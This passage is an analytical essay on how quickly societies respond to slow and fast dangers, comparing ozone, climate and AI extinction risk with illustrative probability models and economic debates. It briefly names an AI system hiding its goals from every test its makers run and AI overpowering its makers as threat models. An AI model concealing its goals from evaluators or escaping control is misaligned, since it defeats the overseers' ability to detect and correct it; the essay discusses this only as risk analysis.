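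The incidents therefore acted as a warning shot for the companies and, at most, a weak one for governments. Governments could still respond more strongly, since passing a law takes longer than making an announcement. The United States passed its first national rules on CFC sprays four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, so the absence of a new AI law within three months is little evidence that none will follow.

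The company pauses are harder to classify. OpenAI stopped some of its work within weeks of the first incident and, if Press Trust of India is right about the cause, much more of it within days of the second. No government has regulated anything that quickly. If Irving is right that fewer than ten people could slow AI development, companies' decisions might be the most important part of the response.

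A company that pauses on its own can resume whenever it chooses. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after it announced the August pause, and began releasing Astra six days after that. Another serious incident followed within three weeks, so although the pause may have made the company's systems safer, it didn't solve the problem. Competitors could keep working during a pause, and a company that paused for long would lose customers and investors.

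Two weeks is short even by the standards of AI. At the rate METR measured in January, the time horizon grows by about 12% in two weeks. A pause of that length would delay a dangerous system by two weeks at most, unless the company used the time to make lasting improvements in safety.

When DuPont responded to the ozone hole in March 1988 by announcing that it would stop making CFCs, governments had already signed a treaty that restricted its competitors too. Its decision sped up a change that it couldn't easily reverse. The pauses in 2026 lacked such an agreement, but they would be part of a societal response in the same sense if they led to rules about when companies must stop and who decides that they can start again. The pauses show that some companies can react quickly, but without such rules, society depends on their willingness to do so again.

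### What three records can support

| Danger | Credible warning | Binding rule | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987; in force 1989 | Chlorine falling from about 1993; healing reported in 2016 |
| Climate change | 1979 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997; in force 2005 | Slower growth in emissions and lower forecasts since 2015; no lasting fall in emissions |
| Extinction from AI | 2023 | EU AI Act, in force 2024; fines for general-purpose models from 2026 | None established |

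The response times in the table are not directly comparable. The AI Act, which looks fastest, is a European Union law, though it also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, while the other two rules are international treaties. Progress is also harder to measure for AI. Scientists can measure the chlorine in a sample of air, but regulators have no agreed measure of AI risk that would show whether the AI Act has reduced the chance of extinction.

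Ozone depletion and climate change are similar enough to test the claim that slow onset leads to delay. In both cases, long-lived gases built up over decades and threatened harm to people in the future. Governments agreed on a strong treaty for ozone and a weak one for climate. Both problems developed about equally slowly, so the difference probably came from the number of polluters, the cost of substitutes and the benefits to the countries that acted first. Gardiner's account of why people postpone action explains part of the climate record, but institutions sometimes deal with slow dangers successfully.

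AI resembles both ozone depletion and climate change in some ways. A few companies build the most advanced AI systems, just as a few companies made CFCs. But nobody has a safe substitute for a superhuman AI system, and governments see AI as a source of wealth and military power, so restraint seems to require a large sacrifice. If the ozone case shows that governments act quickly when they have to sacrifice little, it gives little reason to expect quick action on AI unless researchers find ways to make AI safe without a large sacrifice.

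Three cases can't establish how long societies generally take to respond. Ozone is famous because the response worked and climate change because it has been so hard, while the response to AI has barely begun. The two older cases show at most that a binding global treaty can take more than a decade after a credible warning, even under good conditions. A takeoff of about three years, as in Davidson's model, would be over long before then.

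Governments have acted much faster in emergencies. In early 2020, most closed schools and restricted travel within a few weeks because of COVID-19. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link between their capitals within eight months and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within ten. The crisis may be the best example of a successful warning shot, a near-catastrophe that prompted governments to act.

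The test ban was agreed quickly partly because diplomats had been negotiating one since the 1950s. The Montreal Protocol also built on earlier talks, and the European Union could regulate general-purpose AI soon after ChatGPT appeared because it already had a draft law to amend. Response time therefore depends on when people start preparing. A government that drafts its emergency rules before an AI disaster could save years, provided it gets enough warning to use them.

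## How much speed should change an extinction estimate

Ozone, climate and AI are too few cases to give a probability that societies will respond to a danger in time. Arithmetic can still show how much that probability matters and how far the number of chances to correct course could change it. The inputs in the examples below are round numbers chosen to illustrate the reasoning, not estimates.

### One chance against ten

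The extinction risk from a danger, over a stated period, is the product of two probabilities:

R = L × F

L, the lethality, is the chance that the danger would arise and kill everyone if nobody responded. F is the chance that every attempt to correct course fails. A correction is anything that prevents extinction. For example, a society that kept burning coal but moved its last farms to cooler land in time would count as having corrected course.

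Suppose each chance to respond succeeds with probability 0.3, and failing at one doesn't affect the next. With n chances, the probability F that they all fail is 0.7ⁿ. The response fails 70% of the time against a fast danger that allows one chance, and 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰) against a slow danger that allows ten. If the two dangers are equally lethal, the fast one is about 25 times as likely to cause extinction.

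That is a big effect from speed alone, but it is smaller than the factor of 100 between Ord's estimates for AI and climate change. To explain the rest of the gap, AI would have to be about four times as lethal as climate change if nobody responded to either.

Most of the ratio comes from the climate side, where F can fall towards zero. On the AI side, F can't exceed 1, so removing the only chance to respond would raise the risk by less than half, from 0.7L to L. For the response alone to explain a hundredfold gap, the chance of failing on climate must be 1% or less. The argument from speed therefore depends mainly on the claim that people will almost certainly do enough about climate change to survive it, and less on claims about AI.

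The ratio is also very sensitive to the success rate, because the rate's effect compounds over the nine extra chances. The ratio is 2.6 if each chance succeeds with probability 0.1, 25 at 0.3, and 99 at 0.4, which is nearly all of Ord's gap. Nobody can measure this rate well enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4.

### Weaker assumptions

Only the chances to respond that come before the point of no return count. If a society reviews its climate policy ten times in a century but loses control of the outcome after the third review, the other seven come too late to change it. The probability that all three useful chances fail is 34%, and the ratio falls to about 2.

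Chances can also fail together, for the reasons that Gardiner and Kemp give. Suppose some shared cause, such as a war or a powerful industry, has a 0.2 probability of defeating every attempt. One chance then fails 76% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) and all ten fail 22% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028), for a ratio of about 3.4. More chances would hardly help, because the probability of failure can't drop below 20% and so the ratio can't rise above 3.8.

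Not knowing how good societies are at this kind of response has a similar effect. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. The average is still 0.3, so a society with one chance still fails 70% of the time. With ten chances, it fails 35% of the time if the true rate is 0.1 and almost never if it is 0.5, which averages to about 17%. The ratio between the one-chance and ten-chance failure rates drops from 25 to 4, although the two dangers are the same as before.

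| Illustrative assumptions | One chance fails | All the slow danger's chances fail | Ratio | Factor left to explain in a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent chances | 70% | 2.8% | 25 | 4 |
| Three independent chances | 70% | 34% | 2.0 | 49 |
| Ten chances, shared cause at 0.2 | 76% | 22% | 3.4 | 29 |
| Three chances, shared cause at 0.2 | 76% | 47% | 1.6 | 62 |
| Ten chances, success rate either 0.1 or 0.5 | 70% | 17% | 4.0 | 25 |

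These changes all favour people who doubt that slowness helps much, but a change in the other direction is just as reasonable. People may get better at responding as the harm becomes obvious. If the success rate starts at 0.3 and rises by five percentage points each time, ten chances all fail only 0.035% of the time, and the ratio is nearly 2,000. However, returning the shared cause to 0.2 brings the ratio back to 3.8.

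The main disagreement is about the shared cause, which could defeat every response to the slow danger. If the probability of that is more than 1%, speed can't produce a hundredfold gap, whatever the success rate and however many chances there are to respond.

For emission cuts, 1% looks far too low because governments have missed most of their chances for the same few reasons. But 20% looks far too high for bare survival, because scattered communities can adapt without a worldwide agreement and the shared cause would have to make all of them fail. A nuclear war that wrecked the world's industry might come close to doing that, as in Kemp's extinction scenario.

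But if those communities would survive because their land stays habitable, then lethality is low. Much of the apparent benefit of time would then come from limits on how much of the Earth warming can make uninhabitable.

### Fast and slow takeoff

The same model can show how much takeoff speed matters to an AI estimate. Suppose a fast takeoff allows one chance and a slow one allows five, each again with a success rate of 0.3. Failure is 70% in a fast takeoff and 17% in a slow one. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should put overall failure at about 43%. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% probability should put it at about 22%.

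If two people disagreed widely about takeoff but agreed on everything else, their estimates would differ by a factor of two, such as 10% and 5%. Even going from certainty of a fast takeoff to certainty of a slow one changes the estimate by a factor of only about four. The effect is smaller still with the shared cause at 0.2, where moving from even odds to 10% lowers the chance of failure from 55% to 38%. For AI, a shared cause might be a system that hides its goals from every test its makers know how to run, or a commercial race that overrides every warning.

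On Yudkowsky's view, practice on weaker systems doesn't count as a real attempt, so takeoff speed hardly affects the estimate. Speed matters most to people who think each attempt has a moderate probability of success, because people who expect every attempt to fail, or the first to work, get the same estimate at any speed.

In the original example, speed explains a factor of at most 25, and about 2 under assumptions that are at least as plausible, so it doesn't account for all of Ord's hundredfold gap. The rest has to come from lethality or from another premise, such as a higher success rate against warming because people already know the remedy.

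### Counting slowness once

L describes what would happen if nobody responded, but published estimates are usually estimates of R and already allow for some response.

Suppose an analyst believes that warming would have a 1 in 50 chance of causing extinction if nobody adapted, expects adaptation to prevent extinction in 19 out of 20 such cases, and so publishes an estimate of 1 in 1,000. A reader who then divides this by 25 because warming is slow gets 1 in 25,000, but has counted adaptation twice, since the published estimate already includes it. A reader would make the same mistake with AI by multiplying an estimate because AI is fast when that estimate already assumes a late and hurried response.

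McAleese thinks the chance of catastrophe might have been 90% or higher if a superintelligent system had appeared before anyone had worked on making it safe. Ord's 10% estimate allows for decades of such work. If both numbers were right, the safety work Ord expects would already have lowered his estimate by a factor of nine.

New evidence about speed can still justify revising an estimate if it differs from what the estimate assumed. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from climate change at 1 in 1,000, assuming ten independent opportunities to prevent it, each 30% likely to succeed. If they then learn that only three of those opportunities come before the point of no return, the probability that all fail rises from 2.8% to 34%, so their estimate should rise twelvefold, to about 1 in 80. Observing that warming is slow justifies no change, because the estimate already accounts for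 it.

### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. The dam is worth 50 if the valley is ordinary (a 60% chance) and −50 if it holds something irreplaceable (a 40% chance), so building now is worth 10 on average. But if surveys over the next ten years will reveal which kind of valley it is, the government can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary. Even if the delay reduces the dam's value to 40, waiting is worth 60% of 40, or 24, which is 14 more than building now.

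For climate policy, the logic could support either cutting emissions now or waiting, because both choices are partly irreversible. A country that builds wind farms will have wasted the money if warming turns out to be harmless, but if it burns coal instead and warming turns out to be dangerous, it can't easily remove the carbon dioxide from the air.

Fisher and Le (2014), in *Reflections on Climate Policy*, argue that economic models are wrong to treat lost investment and climate change alike, because the lost investment lasts for years or decades and the change in the climate lasts for centuries or millennia. They add that an irreversible investment in clean energy is usually compared with doing nothing, when the alternative is often a new coal plant, which ties up money for just as long. In their view, the option worth protecting is a stable climate, which requires cutting emissions early.

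One proposal was to hold carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million. The level is now about 425 and rising by about 3 a year. At that rate it will pass 450 in eight or nine years, so little time is left to meet the target.

AI seems to have the same asymmetry in a stronger form. A company that pauses can start again, though it may fall behind its rivals, while nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. But waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. A government that surveys its valley for ten years will learn what is there. If researchers went ten years without building more powerful AI, they might learn a lot about existing systems but rather little about the ones they fear.

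Waiting also adds some risk, which McAleese explains by distinguishing two kinds. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk comes from passing through one dangerous event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent system. Delay could make the step safer, but it also prolongs exposure to state risks that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. On his figures, a year's delay lowers the AI risk by about one percentage point and adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, so delay is clearly worthwhile if natural dangers are the only state risks counted. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would add much more, so whether a long delay is worthwhile depends on them.

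### Weitzman, Nordhaus and mid-course correction

The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about whether the chance to correct course later makes catastrophic warming less worrying now. Nordhaus had built the best-known models of climate economics, which recommended modest emission cuts at first and stricter ones over time. Weitzman (2009) objected in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that such models neglect extreme outcomes.

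Weitzman's argument concerns how quickly very bad outcomes become unlikely. Suppose each step towards the extreme makes the loss ten times as large. If each step is also twenty times less likely, it adds half as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total is finite. If each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the step before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman's dismal theorem is that a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give a usable answer.

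He thought climate change probably has a fat tail because nobody has experience of extreme warming to learn the odds from. Averaging over several possible sets of odds puts more probability on extreme outcomes than any single moderate set would. This is why, in the example above, not knowing whether the success rate was 0.1 or 0.5 raised the chance of ten straight failures from 2.8% to 17%.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that a total loss of consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, he pointed out, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny its chance of hitting the Earth. He also used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. He called this limit uncomfortably high, but any firm limit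 keeps the expected loss finite.

Nordhaus then looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the country-years, usually because of war or turmoil in commodity prices, but the tail wasn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is useful evidence about how societies cope with shocks, but a collapsing country can import food and send refugees abroad, which the world as a whole can't do. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, likewise says the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

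In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman largely gave up the infinite result but kept his conclusion. He accepted that cutting off the tail somewhere removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the tail is cut, and nobody knows the right place. Low extinction estimates for climate have the same problem, because the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 depends entirely on the part of the distribution where there are no data.

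According to Weitzman, the final defence offered by Nordhaus and other critics was that people could wait, learn how bad the warming will be, and change course if disaster looms. He agreed that this would be right for a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, which leaves the air quickly, but carbon dioxide stays much longer. He reported that about 70% of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air after 10 years, 35% after 100, 20% after 1,000 and 5% after 100,000. He called reliance on a later correction "more an article of faith" than science, though he accepted that whether people could learn enough in time was a legitimate open question. No cost-benefit model then treated such learning formally.

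Both economists were arguing about the expected loss of welfare, of which extinction is only the most extreme case, but their disagreement is easy to express in the model. Nordhaus expected several good chances to respond late in the process. Weitzman suspected that by the time the signal was clear, few chances would remain before the point of no return.

Evidence since 2009 supports Nordhaus more than Weitzman on the point that matters for extinction. Scientists have slowly learned more about climate sensitivity, and its highest values now look much less likely. Warming also roughly stops when emissions do, so a late correction can still cap the temperature, which matters far more for survival than returning to the old climate. Weitzman is still right that a correction might come too late to bring the temperature back below a dangerous threshold. He accepted that reflecting sunlight could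 lower temperatures in an emergency, but thought it had fat-tailed problems of its own.

Gerlagh and Liski (2016) added learning to the calculation of how high a carbon price should be. In their analysis, the price should grow faster than the economy while warming is still too slight to reveal much about the long-run harm. Once there has been enough warming that a catastrophe could have happened but hasn't, its absence is reassuring, so the price can grow more slowly. Together, these effects keep the price growing at roughly the same rate as the economy for the next century. A decade without catastrophe is reassuring only if the catastrophe could have happened in that decade. By the same reasoning, we can learn little from years of harmless chatbots about systems that could overpower their makers.

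### Preparing for a fast takeoff and working for a slow one

If speed halves or doubles the AI risk, people might try to change that speed. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered this in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group on large-scale risks. They called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades, and they gave three reasons to prefer a slow one.

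In a slow takeoff, safety researchers could see what they were dealing with. Work done before anyone knows what form advanced AI will take may turn out to be useless, and work done during a slow takeoff could be several times as valuable. The danger would also be obvious to far more people, which might bring in hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done until then. Competitors would have time to catch up, so power would stay spread among several systems and their owners, and the world would depend less on any one system behaving well. The two authors weren't sure that spreading power this way would be good overall, but thought it would at least buy time.

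They drew two conclusions from this that seem to conflict: people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence its speed, but safety researchers should mostly work on the assumption that takeoff will be fast.

The second follows from diminishing returns. Suppose researchers will complete 100 years' worth of work in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, and each doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra year of work then does 100 times as much good in the fast case. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10% chance, a year of work aimed at it is worth about eleven times as much as a year aimed at the slow case. Work aimed at the slow case is worth more only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 1%.

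A reader of the essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether this depends on how hard the problem is. If making AI safe takes at least 5,000 years of work, a 101st year would make no difference, and the extra effort should go to the slow case after all. Another participant replied that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody knows how hard the problem is and sensible planning should cover a wide range of difficulties. That seems right as long as the range really is wide, but someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would make a much larger adjustment.

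The argument's weakest claim is that a slow takeoff would bring in hundreds of times as much work. In the model, a slow takeoff helps only if people use the extra chances it gives them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought public support could match or exceed the support for work on climate change, because people would see the danger as imminent. Climate change did eventually attract enormous effort, but that took decades, and a five-year takeoff would count as slow by their definition.

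Pushing for a slow takeoff can also conflict with other aims. The essay gives the example of AI modelled closely on the brain, which many safety researchers opposed because its workings would be hard to understand and control. But a system that is hard for people to understand may also be less able to improve itself, which would slow the takeoff, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that it might be the better choice. They also worried that by warning about self-improving AI, researchers might advertise its power to people who would then build it. AI companies now publish how much of their research AI does, so this possibility has long been public.

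### Which work to do when

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) examines how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His case for doing the work later is what he calls nearsightedness. Distant dangers are hard to see clearly, so someone who spends a decade on one may find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that others would have solved the problem anyway.

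Several things favour working early:

- **Course setting:** a change of direction does more good the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement:** skills, influence and better organisation pay off for longer.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in stages, each waiting for the last, and extra people can't shorten it much.

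Ord was least sure of the last of these, since examples from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If so, moving an hour from specific research to growth or direction would have multiplied its value by a hundred. He therefore thought people should build up money, skills and support first, and turn to specific research as the danger approached. He allowed for some early research, mainly to find out whether the danger was credible and to attract academics to the field.

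Ord based this advice on surveys that gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk arrived. Twelve of those years have passed and many forecasts have moved earlier, so by his reasoning the balance should have shifted a long way towards direct work. He estimated that invested money takes two or three decades to buy twice as much labour, which is too long if Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away.

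Planning only for that case would be rash. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to tell when AI will transform the world, and that people should divide up the work with this uncertainty in mind. A field of several thousand people can pursue both projects that produce results in two years and projects that take twenty, while one person has to choose between them.

### Slow dangers that can't wait

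Early work on climate change is worthwhile even though the worst effects are distant, because people already know what to do. Early work is wasteful when people don't know what will help, but a solar farm built in 2026 will not turn out to have addressed the wrong problem. Replacing an energy system also takes many steps that must happen in order, because grids, factories and trained workers have to be in place before much of what depends on them.

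A distant harm can also leave little time to prevent it. At the current rate, fossil fuels will add about 370 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the next ten years. On Weitzman's figures, about 130 billion tonnes of that will still be in the air a century later, and 74 billion a thousand years later. Those ten years could also push an ice sheet past its point of no return. A fast-moving danger that hasn't begun could leave more room for delay, if researchers will soon know much more about it.

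These are strong reasons to cut emissions now, but they have little to do with extinction, since people can move away from rising seas. The extinction case for early action rests on unlikely events, such as a feedback that scientists have missed or a war in a hotter and poorer world. These events still justify acting early, because a late correction would be least able to fix them.

Whether this effort competes with work on AI depends on whether money or political attention is scarce. The economist Robert Pindyck, whom Fisher and Le criticise, imagined that society might pay 10% of its income to avert a climate catastrophe and another 10% for each of several others. The total would soon reach 60% or 70%, which nobody would agree to pay. Fisher and Le answer that how much people would pay doesn't matter if prevention costs much less. They put the cost of their climate target at 1% to 2% of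 world output. This is somewhat optimistic, since the IPCC figures they cite for a similar target rise to 3.8% by 2100, but even that leaves plenty of money for other dangers. Political attention is harder to expand, because a legislature with time for only one major bill this year has to choose between climate and AI.
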